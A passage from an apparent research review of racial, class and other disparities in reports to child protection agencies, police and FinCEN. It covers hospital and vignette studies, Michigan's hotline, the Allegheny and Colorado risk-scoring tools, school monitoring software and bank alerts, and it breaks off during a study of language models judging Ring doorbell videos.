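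Reports to agencies also differ by insurance. In a study of Washington State records by Rebbe and colleagues, publicly insured children had a significantly higher risk of being reported than privately insured children, according to Kayton, Staab and colleagues (2023) in *Health Inequities in Pediatric Trauma*. Published accounts disagree about what the study found on race. Kayton and colleagues say that children of Asian and Pacific Islander mothers were less likely to be reported than children of White mothers, while *Reframing Child Protection in Emergency Medicine* says that Asian children were more likely to be reported.

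### Drug use in pregnancy

Drug tests are a more objective way to compare cases than injury studies, which depend on experts to decide which cases are alike. For *The Prevalence of Illicit-Drug or Alcohol Use During Pregnancy* (1990), Chasnoff, Landress and Barrett tested women at public clinics and private practices in Pinellas County, Florida. Black and White women tested positive at similar rates, but health workers reported the Black women to the authorities about ten times as often. The researchers tested women whether or not a doctor suspected drug use, so unequal testing can't explain the difference in reporting.

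Despite the similar overall rates, cocaine use was more common among the Black women and cannabis use among the White women. Health workers may have considered cocaine more dangerous, which could explain part of the gap in reporting, but the difference in cocaine use was much smaller than the ten-to-one difference in reports. The study is still one of the clearest examples of unequal reporting of similar conduct, though it covers only one county at the height of public alarm about crack cocaine.

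### Invented cases

An experiment can present cases that are identical except for the detail being tested. In *Racial and Gender Bias in Child Maltreatment Reporting Decisions*, Ayres, Qin and Drall (2024) asked 4,000 Americans how likely they would be to report the parents in ten short descriptions based on real events. The researchers randomly gave the parent and child White-, Black- or Hispanic-sounding names and varied whether each was male or female. Because respondents saw the names at random, any average difference in their answers must come from the names.

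Respondents were less likely to report families with non-White names, more likely to report fathers than mothers, and less likely to report when the child was a boy. These differences were largest for vignettes of intermediate severity. When a parent does something plainly harmless or plainly dangerous, most people agree on whether to report it, so the name makes little difference.

In a second experiment, on calls to the police, Sola and Kubrin (2023), in *Making the call*, played 2,038 Americans recordings about a group of young men. They described the men as Black or White and made the events either more serious or more ambiguous. On average, the men's race made no difference to how threatened respondents felt or how much they wanted the police, although Sola and Kubrin had predicted that both would be higher for the Black men. In the version with young Black men, however, very conservative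 respondents were keener to call the police than moderates were, and very liberal respondents were less keen.

An average bias of zero can therefore hide biases in both directions. These don't cancel out for the person reported, whose chance of a police visit depends on who is watching. Residents of a conservative neighborhood and a liberal one could differ considerably in how readily they report the same young man.

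Sola and Kubrin drew their interest in ambiguity from jury research. According to the "liberation hypothesis", jurors are freer to follow their own preferences, including racial ones, when the evidence is weak or mixed than when it is strong. Studies of criminal sentencing have found mixed support for this hypothesis. The reporting experiment by Ayres and colleagues fits it, even though the bias they found favored non-White families.

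### Why the vignettes and the hospitals disagree

Differences in surveillance can explain why non-White families are reported more often in national figures even though people are slower to report them in the vignette experiment. If reporters see one group twice as often as another but are 10% less likely to report what they see, that group still gets 1.8 times as many reports per head. Surveillance can't explain why some doctors in hospitals have been quicker to report non-White families, because the hospital studies compare children whom doctors have already examined.

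The two kinds of study tested different people. Ayres and colleagues surveyed the general public, while professionals make most of the reports that agencies accept. In the survey, mandated reporters were more likely to report than others, but a teacher filling in an online survey isn't under the same pressure as a doctor treating an injured child under a legal deadline.

A doctor also learns more about a family than its name. Insurance, clothes, housing, the parents' manner and the hospital's past dealings with the family may all affect the doctor's suspicion, and many of these are signs of class. A vignette holds them constant. If doctors react mainly to signs of poverty, minority families will face more reports in a hospital even when changing only the name has no effect. Lane and colleagues adjusted for insurance, which makes class a less convincing explanation of their result, but insurance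 is a crude measure of what a doctor sees.

People's survey answers may also differ from their behavior. Some respondents probably noticed that the names signaled race and took care not to seem prejudiced. Others may have thought that a report would harm a Black or Hispanic family more than a White one. Either motive could be weaker in a busy emergency department. Ayres and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to real reports. They add that the experiment can't show whether people should report one group more or the other less.

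The hospital records and the vignettes conflict less than they seem to, since most hospitals in Hymel and colleagues' study showed no clear gap and the strongest hospital evidence of bias dates from the 1990s. On balance, the hospital records deserve more weight on how professionals behave, because they contain actual reports. The vignettes are better evidence that race alone doesn't make ordinary Americans more eager to report a family.

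### When the observers or the law change

When US schools closed in spring 2020, a whole group of reporters stopped seeing children, which created a natural experiment. Reports to child protection agencies fell sharply. School staff normally make about a fifth of the reports that agencies accept, and children are unlikely to have suddenly become so much safer at home, so most of the fall probably happened because fewer adults were seeing them. But the pandemic also kept children away from doctors and relatives, so we can't tell from the closures alone how much of the fall came from losing contact with teachers.

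School calendars allow a cleaner comparison, because teachers stop seeing children every summer and see them again in the fall. Age cutoffs for school entry allow another. A child born just before the cutoff meets teachers a year earlier than a child born just after it, although their families are alike on average. A jump in reports when school resumes, or between children on either side of the cutoff, measures the effect of being seen by teachers. If agencies substantiate the additional reports about as often as others, teachers are uncovering harm that nobody else had reported.

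Exposure to institutions that report families contributes to inequality when it differs between groups. Schools see nearly every school-age child, so they probably spread scrutiny more evenly than the police or benefits offices do. Sheely, who studies social policy at the University of Toronto, finds that a family's risk of a report from each institution depends on the child's age and race, and points to heightened surveillance of Black families with infants, years before those children start school.

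When a state makes everyone a mandated reporter, the change mostly affects neighbors, relatives and strangers, because professionals already had a duty to report. Mandated reporters were more willing to report in the vignette experiment, which may be an effect of the legal duty, or may be because teachers and doctors are more alert to abuse than other people. Comparing reports per head across states can't show whether a universal duty increases reporting, because the states that impose one also differ from the rest in their agencies and poverty rates.

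Some states also require a report when a person "suspects" maltreatment, and others when the person "believes" it is happening. Suuberg's *"Believe" States and "Suspect" States* summarizes a 2023 comparison by researchers at Vanderbilt University and Penn State. "Suspect" states had higher rates of referrals made or screened in, but lower rates of substantiated reports, as we would expect if "suspect" sets a lower threshold and brings in weaker cases. The researchers said that the wording could be having an effect and that other explanations needed study. State totals also can't show which families the additional reports concern.

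This result is in slight tension with the survey of American and German pediatricians, whose ideas of reasonable suspicion varied more within each country than between the two. Both findings can be right, since a single word might shift the average threshold while individual doctors still differ widely. Some doctors don't follow the wording at all. *Reframing Child Protection in Emergency Medicine* cites a study in which clinicians reported only 73% of the children they thought "likely" or "very likely" to have been abused.

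### The Michigan hotline

The most rigorous natural experiment is in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023), which studied two decisions in Michigan's child protection system. A screener listens to a hotline call, typically for about 15 minutes, and decides whether to open an investigation. If the screener opens one, an investigator visits the family and decides whether to place the child in foster care. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* used 206,570 calls to study the screeners' decisions and 244,576 investigations to study the investigators' decisions.

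They wanted to compare Black and White children who faced equal danger at home. They measured danger by whether the agency investigated the family again within six months. This works for children who stay at home but not for those in foster care, because nobody can know what would have happened if they had stayed. If investigators removed the Black children in greatest danger, for example, the Black children left at home would look safer than Black children in general.

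Baron and colleagues used the hotline's rota to solve this problem. Each call goes to whichever screener has waited longest, so screeners on the same shift receive similar mixtures of cases by chance. If a screener's calls almost never led to foster care, nearly all of the children in those calls would stay at home, and the researchers could use their later records to measure how much danger there was in a typical mixture of calls. Many screeners have foster care rates close to zero, though none has a rate of exactly zero. By extending the trend among these screeners to zero, the researchers estimated that 12.9% of the Black children and 14.1% of the White children in all calls would face a new investigation if they stayed at home.

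With these averages, they could work out how screeners treated children in equal danger. For each race:

Share of endangered children whom screeners send to investigation = 1 − (share of all children who are screened out and later investigated ÷ share of all children in danger)

Suppose that 14% of the children in a group are in danger, and that 5% of the group are children whom screeners turned away and the agency later investigated. Screeners then missed 5 of every 14 endangered children and sent the other 9 (64%) to investigation. A similar calculation gives the investigation rate for children who were not in danger. The unwarranted disparity is the average of the racial gaps in these two rates, weighted by how many children are in danger and how many are not.

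Investigators also take cases in rotation within local teams, so the researchers could repeat the method for the second decision. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, and a positive number means staff acted more often on Black children than on White children in equal danger.

| Decision | How often staff take it | Average gap | Gap among children in danger | Gap among other children | Share of the final gap |
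|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener opens an investigation | 60% of calls | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 13–19% |
| Investigator places the child in foster care | 3.4% of investigations | 1.7 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 81–87% |
| Call ends in foster care | 2.0% of calls | 1.1 | 4.0 | about 0.5 | 100% |

The final gap of 1.1 points means that a call about a Black child was 55% more likely to end in foster care. Screeners account for a small share of that gap because few investigations lead to foster care. For every 100 calls about each group, screeners send about five more Black children to investigation than White children in equal danger. Investigators place only 3% to 4% of investigated children, so these five add around 0.15 to 0.2 of a placement, which is 14% to 18% of the 1.1-point gap. Screeners matter much more if the harm is the investigation itself, because their five-point gap affects many more families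 than the foster care gap does.

The screening result hardly depends on the extrapolation. Whether all or none of the children in foster care would have faced a new investigation at home, the gap lies between about 4.95 and 5.1 points. For investigators, the same extreme assumptions give a range of 1.2 to 2.1 points.

The measure of danger is a bigger weakness, because it relies on new investigations, which require new reports. If reporters are too quick to report Black families, the measure makes Black children look more endangered than they are, and the true disparities are larger than the estimates. Baron and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite Lane and colleagues' hospital study as a reason to take it seriously.

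Their study doesn't test reporters directly, but it found that the average call about a Black child involved slightly less danger than the average call about a White child. This could happen because people needed less evidence to report a Black family, or because the two groups had different mixtures of mild and severe cases, so it is only weak evidence of unequal thresholds for reporting.

Another study by two of the same researchers seems to contradict the result for investigators. Baron, Goldstein and Ryan (2023), in *The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare*, found that in most states' foster care systems, Black children are over-represented mainly because agencies investigate them more. Investigators then remove Black and White children at similar rates. But similar rates amount to equal treatment only if the investigated children face similar danger. In Michigan, 15.5% of the investigated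 Black children and 17.5% of the White ones would have faced a new investigation if left at home, so even identical removal rates would have hidden some unwarranted disparity. The 2023 study is more useful for explaining why Black children are over-represented in foster care, and the Michigan method is more useful for testing whether officials treat similar children alike.

It is also unclear which group the Michigan disparity harms. Among children in danger, 8.5% of Black children and 4.5% of White children ended up in foster care. Earlier research found that foster care in Michigan improved children's later schooling and reduced their contact with the criminal justice system. Baron and colleagues therefore suggest that the agency may be failing endangered White children by leaving them at home. White investigators were 8.4 percentage points more likely to remove an endangered Black child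 than an endangered White child, while Black investigators were 5.7 points more likely to remove the White child. Investigators seem to give parents of their own race the benefit of the doubt, and most investigators in Michigan are White.

### Ambiguity and the position of the threshold

The studies disagree about where unequal treatment occurs. In the hospitals it was concentrated among children at low risk of abuse, in the vignettes at intermediate severity, and in Michigan's foster care decisions among children in danger. A simple model can reconcile these results. Suppose that reporters score their suspicion of each family from 0 to 100 and report families that score 30 or more, and that prejudice adds five points to the score of every family in one group. The added points change the outcome only for families whose evidence merits a score between 25 and 30, because the rest would be on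 the same side of the threshold without them.

A case is ambiguous when it is near the threshold for acting, which differs by decision. Doctors should report on reasonable suspicion, which is a low bar, so prejudice mostly affects children at low risk. Screeners accept 60% of calls, which puts their threshold in the middle, and the racial gap in their decisions appears among both safe and endangered children. Investigators have a high threshold and place about one child in 30 in foster care. They rarely remove a safe child of either race, so the racial gap is much wider among children in danger (5.8 points) than among the others (0.8). The model fits these results fairly well, but it was made to fit them, and nobody has tested whether changing a threshold shifts the gap.

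If the model is right, the reporting threshold affects who is harmed by bias. With a low threshold, bias mainly harms innocent families in the group that reporters suspect more, but with a high one, reporters also overlook real danger in the group they trust. Lowering the threshold from "believe" to "suspect" would shift the inequality toward families with less evidence against them. OpenAI refers users to the police only for "imminent and credible" risks, so any bias in those decisions would probably appear among alarming conversations rather than mild ones.

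Vague thresholds spread the extra reports caused by prejudice over more families, including some with little evidence against them. Suppose the prejudice stays the same but reporters' thresholds vary evenly between 10 and 50, much as pediatricians disagree about reasonable suspicion. A family whose evidence merits a score of 20 now has a 25% chance of being reported if it belongs to the trusted group and a 37.5% chance if it belongs to the suspected one. With a fixed threshold of 30, neither family would have been reported. If scores are evenly spread, the total number of extra reports about the suspected group is the same with vague thresholds as with a fixed one.

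Vague wording widens the total gap only if it also makes people rely more on race or class. The liberation hypothesis predicts that it does, but the evidence for this in reporting is suggestive at best. None of these studies randomly gave some reporters a precise rule and others a vague one.

### Replacing judgment with rules

Lane and Seltzer describe a hospital where the racial gap in skeletal surveys disappeared after it introduced a guideline for infants with unwitnessed head injuries. Clear criteria for testing seem to have helped, at least there. *Reframing Child Protection in Emergency Medicine* supports standard rules for screening children but warns that standard rules for referring them could expose too many families of every race to child protection agencies.

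A fixed referral rule may still leave later decisions unequal. In *Disparities in child protective services involvement in pediatric traumatic brain injury*, Kim, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) studied a trauma center that automatically refers every child aged two or under with a brain injury to the child protection agency, which then chooses which cases to accept. Hispanic children in that age group had 62% lower odds of child protection involvement than White children with similar injuries and family circumstances. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 9% to 84% lower.

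## Automated systems that already flag people in child protection, schools and banks

Some organizations use software that weighs many facts about a person and produces a score or an alert, rather than a single fixed rule like a hospital's policy of referring every injured toddler. The best evidence on such software comes from child protection, especially in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has scored reported families since 2016. Allegheny's software helps staff decide which reports to investigate, but people still make the reports. Monitoring software in schools and banks is closer to AI-initiated reporting because its alert is often the first sign of a problem, but researchers know much less about whom it affects.

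### How the Allegheny tool scores a family

Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate every allegation of abuse. Staff decide whether to investigate other reports, which mostly allege neglect, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool is meant to inform those decisions. According to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), a screener reads the allegation and then runs the tool. The tool draws on county records about everyone named in the report, including parents, siblings and other household members. These records cover earlier child protection reports, the courts, the county jail and the child's birth. The tool doesn't use race.

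For each child, a statistical model estimates the probability that a court will order the child removed from home within two years. The tool converts this probability into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household. If that score is above 17 and the household has a child of 16 or under, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor has to approve any decision not to. For low scores in families without young children, the tool recommends no investigation. In all other cases the screener sees the number and decides. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

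Allegheny County's Department of Human Services says on its page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, which describes the tool as still in use, that the score estimates the likelihood that a child will experience harm. More precisely, it estimates the likelihood that officials will remove the child. Baron and colleagues found that investigators in Michigan removed Black children more readily than White children in equal danger. If the same happened in Allegheny, a model trained on past removals would give Black families scores that are too high, even if race were not among its inputs, because other records partly reveal race.

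### Why families who use public services leave more data

The Associated Press (2017) reported that the county's "Data Warehouse" held more than 640 million records on about a million people. The records came from 29 areas of social services, including mental health care, drug treatment and public benefits. They include a parent's treatment at a public clinic but not the same treatment from a private therapist.

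Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, argued in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the tool treats the use of public services as a sign of bad parenting, so it monitors poor families and overlooks well-off ones. Allegheny County DHS replied that her account had "numerous inaccuracies".

The most detailed criticism is the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of a version of the tool in use in 2021. The ACLU obtained the model's weights and county data on reports from 2010 to 2014. The data show how much more often some families than others have the kinds of records the county collects.

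| Share of reported households | With a Black member | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has ever been eligible for public benefits | 97% | 80% |
| Someone has ever been in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Someone has ever been on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| The tool would label the household "high risk" | 33% | 20% |

Nearly all reported families had a benefits record, so it does little to separate Black reported families from White ones, but it could do much more to separate poor families from rich ones. The county dropped benefits data from the tool's second version, but Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), a report on the tool's methods, attributes this to changes in the data over time. The version the ACLU studied still used some mental health records. When all other data were identical, such a record for the alleged perpetrator raised the score by up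 to three points, enough to move a family from 15 to the "high risk" range.

Some of these records add almost nothing to the tool's accuracy. When the ACLU retrained the model without juvenile probation data, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who is later removed from home than to one who isn't. The change also cut the share of families with a probation record whom the tool labeled "high risk" by more than 10%. The county could therefore have reduced one source of disparity with very little loss of accuracy.

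Showing one score per household also matters. In one ACLU example, the five-year-old who is the subject of the report scores 5 but a 15-year-old sibling scores 18, so the whole family counts as high risk. When the ACLU compared children individually, Black and non-Black children had similar scores except at the two extremes. Household scores were much more unequal, even among households with the same number of children.

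The audit establishes a disparity but can't show how much of it is unwarranted, because the ACLU had no measure of danger independent of the agency. Jail and probation records may partly reflect biased policing and still help predict which children are in danger.

The tool also uses past reports to score new ones, so a false report from a hostile neighbor can raise a family's score when the next call comes in. Predictive policing has a similar problem, since officers record more crime where the software sends them.

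Disability is also a concern. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) reported that in October 2022 a lawyer complained to the US Justice Department on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care.

### The tool alone and the tool with staff

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares the decisions Allegheny's staff made with those they would have made by following the score alone. The researchers published it after the county sent them corrected data. The table shows the share of children in discretionary reports whom the county investigated, and the share it would have investigated by following the score alone.

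| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool, 2016–2018 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, investigating all high scores | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, investigating only scores that trigger the default | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Stapleton and colleagues highlight the third row, where the racial gap is more than twice as wide as it was under staff decisions. That comparison is a little unfair, because under this rule the county would have investigated more children of both races than staff did. Under the stricter rule in the fourth row, the county would have investigated far fewer children, but the racial gap would still have been wider than under staff decisions.

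Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this exercise is purely theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to work without people. That is a fair defense of Allegheny, but an AI agent that contacts the police unprompted has no screener to overrule it, so the case without people is the relevant one for such agents.

Stapleton and colleagues could not determine whether staff or the tool made better predictions. In their first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate.

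Screeners seem to have used the score with some care. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that, during a period when a technical fault made some scores wrong, screeners were less likely to follow the wrong ones. Their overrides also did not make earlier racial inequality worse.

### Did the tool narrow the racial gap?

The first two rows of the table suggest that the tool changed little. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a larger effect in 79,725 discretionary reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the county introduced the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child. Afterward, the gap shrank by 3.3 points, or 31%, and by 6 points, or 65%, among reports with the highest scores.

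Stapleton and colleagues counted children starting in 2015, while Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports starting in 2010. If the gap was already shrinking before August 2016, the longer comparison would attribute to the tool a change it didn't cause. Rittenhouse and colleagues checked for this and found no sign of an earlier trend. Their year-by-year results show that the overall gap widened again after the initial drop, but the improvement among high-scoring reports lasted.

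The pattern suggests that the tool mainly made staff investigate more of the families with the highest scores, for whom investigation had become the default. Before the tool, staff had been more willing to leave high-scoring White families uninvestigated. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes a similar change at the next stage, where the racial gap in open cases narrowed because the county opened more cases for White children. Black families gained little directly from this, and White families gained only if the investigations helped their children.

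There is some evidence that staff began missing fewer dangerous cases and investigating fewer safe families. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports that staff turned away in the six months before officials removed a child from the same family. These fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports about White children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of reports about Black children. The share of reports that led to an investigation but no substantiated allegation fell by 18% for both groups. But both measures depend on the agency's own later decisions, so they would share any bias in those decisions.

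The evaluations have other weaknesses. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarizes a separate evaluation by Stanford University researchers, who estimated that the investigation gap fell by 32%. That estimate is not statistically significant, and it includes the effects of other policy changes the county made around the same time. Part of the evaluation period also fell in the pandemic. Their findings also conflict on whether screeners became more consistent with one another. The 2019 evaluation found no improvement among 11 screeners, while Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps varied less across 29 screeners.

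The tool probably narrowed the gap somewhat and is unlikely to have widened it. But the gap in screening is small compared with the gap in who gets reported. About half of the discretionary reports concern Black children, in a county where 13.5% of residents are Black. If children had the same racial mix as residents in general, Black children would be reported about six times as often as others. The true ratio is probably lower, because Black residents tend to be younger, but it must still be several times. Once a report arrived, staff were about 1.3 times as likely to investigate it if the child was Black, and this fell to about 1.2 times with the tool. Most of Allegheny's disparity therefore arises before screening, from some mixture of differences in how closely families are watched, reporters' judgment and real differences in danger. Within screening, the score on its own would widen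 the gap, but human review narrows it.

### The randomized trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. They randomly divided the households of 4,681 reported children into two equal groups, and the teams deciding whether to investigate could see the score for only one group. This design is stronger than comparing different years, because other policy changes would have affected both groups equally.

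The tool predicts removal within two years, as Allegheny's does, but it doesn't use the current allegation. Most of its predictive power comes from a household's past contact with child protection. The county set no default response to high scores, and staff were free to ignore them.

Children whose families had a visible score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That estimate is only marginally significant, but a broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment also improved. Grimon and Mills chose the six outcomes in the index, including injuries, in advance, but not how to combine them. The teams achieved this without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring families more often. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history, so they paid more attention to what had changed at home.

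Without the tool, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores. When staff could see the score, the difference was roughly zero. Seeing a low score seems to have reassured staff about families they would otherwise have suspected. In the model of reporting stages, the software reduced the share of innocent people whom staff acted against. But only about 170 children in the trial were Black, and the smallest groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, which gives a percentage a margin of error of about 20 points in either direction. The trial is good evidence that a score can protect some families from suspicion, but the groups were too small to estimate by how much.

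Grimon and Mills also found that the tool roughly halved the differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but these reductions were not statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant result because of a software error. The county's 2024 summary still lists the reduction in hospitalization gaps as significant, citing a 2023 draft.

As in Allegheny, the score would have done worse alone. Grimon and Mills calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated the same number of children but picked those with the highest scores. It would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did without the tool, apparently without protecting those children better. Unaided staff showed no gap for either group, so the disparity would have come from the score, and human review prevented it.

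Some agencies have decided against such tools anyway. Oregon dropped its tool in 2022, and Grimon and Mills say that worries about bias have discouraged other agencies from using them. Parts of at least 11 states were using predictive tools in child protection in 2021, according to the ACLU.

All of these systems are older statistical models that add up entries in a database. Researchers have begun to try language models on the text of referrals. *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare* (Wilkins and Benett, 2025) found an early version of ChatGPT about as accurate as English social workers, but did not test whether the model treated groups differently.

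### Monitoring software in schools

Many US school districts pay a company called Gaggle, whose software scans the email, documents and chats in pupils' school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence, bullying and sexual content. Gaggle's reviewers check what the software flags and alert the school. In an emergency they call school officials, and the police may visit the pupil's home if nobody answers. GoGuardian, a competitor, works mainly through the web browser and can flag searches and pages as well as writing. In March 2025 the Associated Press and *The Seattle Times* reported that Gaggle alone was monitoring about six million pupils.

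Many of the alerts are mistaken. An Associated Press analysis published in August 2025 found that Gaggle had sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, about 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. The company's review had evidently not filtered these out. The AP also described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee who spent a night in jail after the software picked up an offensive joke in a chat. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric hospitalizations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those hospitalizations may have saved a life, but the count can't show how many.

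The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, surveyed teachers and pupils for *Hidden Harms* (2022). It found that 44% of teachers whose schools used monitoring software knew of at least one pupil whom the police had contacted because of the software.

Exposure to monitoring is the most clearly unequal stage. A pupil who has her own laptop and phone can keep private messages and late-night searches away from the school's software, but one whose only computer belongs to the school has all her computer use monitored, including in the evenings and at weekends if the software stays on. Suppose the software mistakenly flags one message in 1,000, and one pupil writes 1,000 personal messages a year on monitored systems while another writes 100. The first can expect one false alarm a year and the second one every ten years, although the software treats each message identically.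 Pupils from poor families are more likely to depend on a school device, so they probably face more alerts for the same conduct.

The software itself has also treated groups differently. Gaggle used to search for words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a word list that includes "gay" will flag gay pupils for things that other pupils have no reason to write. Gaggle removed the words in early 2023 after criticism. In the *Hidden Harms* survey, 29% of LGBTQ pupils said that monitoring had led to them or someone they knew being outed. This figure overstates how often it happens, since several friends may be describing the same incident.

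The evidence for Black pupils is more indirect. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap and colleagues, 2019) found that software trained to detect offensive language was up to twice as likely to flag tweets by African Americans. Gaggle and its competitors look for different things and may use better models, so the gap may not be the same size in their alerts. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey questioned four of the largest companies for a report published in 2022 and found that none had checked whether its alerts disproportionately affected particular groups.

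Unequal flagging is harder to judge for disabled pupils. A pupil with depression is more likely than others to write about self-harm, so even a fair system would flag that pupil more often. The alert could still do harm if it brought a police officer instead of a counselor.

Reviewers and school officials could correct some of these errors or add their own, but no published data break down the alerts they dismiss by race, disability or income. In schools, there is good reason to expect disparity because some students are monitored more than others, and there is some direct evidence of disparity in what the software flags, but there is almost no evidence about the effect of human review.

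### Suspicious activity reports from banks

Banks run the largest automated reporting system of the three. US law requires them to watch for money laundering and other crimes, and to send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Software flags transactions that fit set patterns, such as repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, transfers to countries the bank considers risky, or sums that don't match the customer's stated job. An employee reviews each alert and decides whether the bank should file a report. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to FinCEN.

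Few bank alerts lead to follow-up by law enforcement. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 institutions. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed some 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median institution, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. If those rates held at every institution, 10,000 alerts would produce 400 reports and 16 follow-ups.

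The banks have an interest in making the rules look wasteful. Their measure also misses some uses, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without telling the bank that filed a report. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in a 2020 survey that most investigators at six federal agencies had used these reports. A report that nobody follows up at once may still matter to the police or the customer years later.

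The patterns that trigger alerts are more common among some groups. Immigrants are more likely to send money abroad, and low-paid workers and small shopkeepers often deal in cash. Muslim customers may give to charities that work in war zones, or have names that resemble those on sanctions lists. The law can add to the difference, because banks must generally report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, while the threshold is $2,000 for money transmitters, which many immigrants use to send money home. But many poor people's transactions are too small to reach either threshold, and banks' software has little data on people without bank accounts. Low income could therefore raise or lower a person's chance of a report.

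Survey evidence is consistent with the concern about Muslim customers but doesn't prove it. In a 2022 poll by the Institute for Social Policy and Understanding, which studies American Muslims, about a quarter of Muslim respondents reported banking problems, such as closed accounts and questions about transactions. That was roughly twice the share in the general public. A bank may close an account after filing several reports on a customer or for other reasons, and it usually won't explain why.

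Federal law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them, or even to confirm that a report exists. Customers therefore can't challenge mistaken reports, and researchers can't ask customers about them. The report form has no field for race or religion, so even FinCEN could compare groups only by guessing from names, addresses or nationality. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of any disparity comes from the transactions that banks see, the patterns in their software or the employees who review the alerts.

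In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators tried to reduce the number of weak reports by telling banks that a cash transaction near $10,000 does not by itself require one. This should help shopkeepers who honestly deposit their cash earnings, but nobody can check whether it does without data on whom banks report.

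## Tests of how language models decide to call the police or report

Unlike the older scoring tools and bank software, a language model can read a conversation or watch a video and judge whether someone should call the police. Few studies that let an AI agent send a report also vary who the suspect is. Studies that vary the suspect's race usually ask the model only for a judgment, so the evidence on unequal reporting comes from combining studies that each cover part of the question.

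### Doorbell videos

The test closest to a real decision about the police used models that are now old. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet on frames from 928 videos that owners of Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras had posted online in 2019. Each video showed one person near a home in the Los Angeles, San Francisco or New York area. Paid annotators recorded what the person did, the person's gender and skin tone, and whether it was day or night. In 39% of the videos, they saw a theft or break-in. In the rest, the person waited at the door, left quickly or talked to a resident.

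The researchers told the models that the video showed "an unfamiliar person near someone's home". They asked "Is there a crime happening?" and "Should the police be called?" separately, three times each per video. Gemini never answered yes to the question about crime, while GPT-4 did so in 0.5% of its answers and Claude in 12%. The models recommended calling the police far more often. Gemini and Claude did so in about 45% of responses, and GPT-4 in 20% of the responses in which it gave an answer.

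When annotators saw no crime in a clip, GPT-4 recommended calling the police in 11.9% of responses, Gemini in 38.5% and Claude in 43.0%. When they saw a crime, the rates were 39%, 58% and 47%. Claude's recommendations therefore hardly depended on whether the annotators saw a crime. If a doorbell camera used such a model to call the police, the reports would depend mostly on who comes to the door, and delivery drivers and canvassers go to more doors than most people. But camera owners had picked these clips as worth sharing, so the false-alarm rates for ordinary visitors would probably be lower.

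Whether a video was shot at night influenced Gemini's and Claude's recommendations more than anything the person in it did. After adjustment for other factors, nighttime videos were 33 to 48 percentage points more likely to lead to a recommendation to call the police, depending on the model. GPT-4 advised against calling the police on one visitor because a high-visibility vest and what looked like a clipboard suggested that the person was working. A courier who delivers at night in ordinary clothes might be more likely to be reported.

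Darker skin did not raise the rate of recommendations to call the police, and Gemini made them slightly less often for darker-skinned people, by about six points after adjustment, giving more noncommittal answers instead. Jain and colleagues suspect that developers had worked hard to reduce skin-tone bias because computer vision researchers had given it so much attention.

The results for GPT-4 are the least reliable of the three. The model refused to answer the police question 2,246 times out of 2,784, so its figures are based on the 257 videos for which it gave at least one answer.

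### Two ways to compare neighborhoods

In the study, GPT-4 and Gemini recommended calling the police less often for videos from whiter neighborhoods. Nobody told the models where a video came from, but they could see the houses and streets. This comparison adjusts for the person's activity, gender and skin tone, the time of day, and the neighborhood's median age, income, home prices and share of owner-occupied homes. The estimates imply that the rate is about 12 percentage points lower for GPT-4, and six lower for Gemini, in a neighborhood with 70% White residents than in one with 30%. Claude's estimate was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

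The unadjusted rates give a different impression. The table shows how often each model recommended the police.

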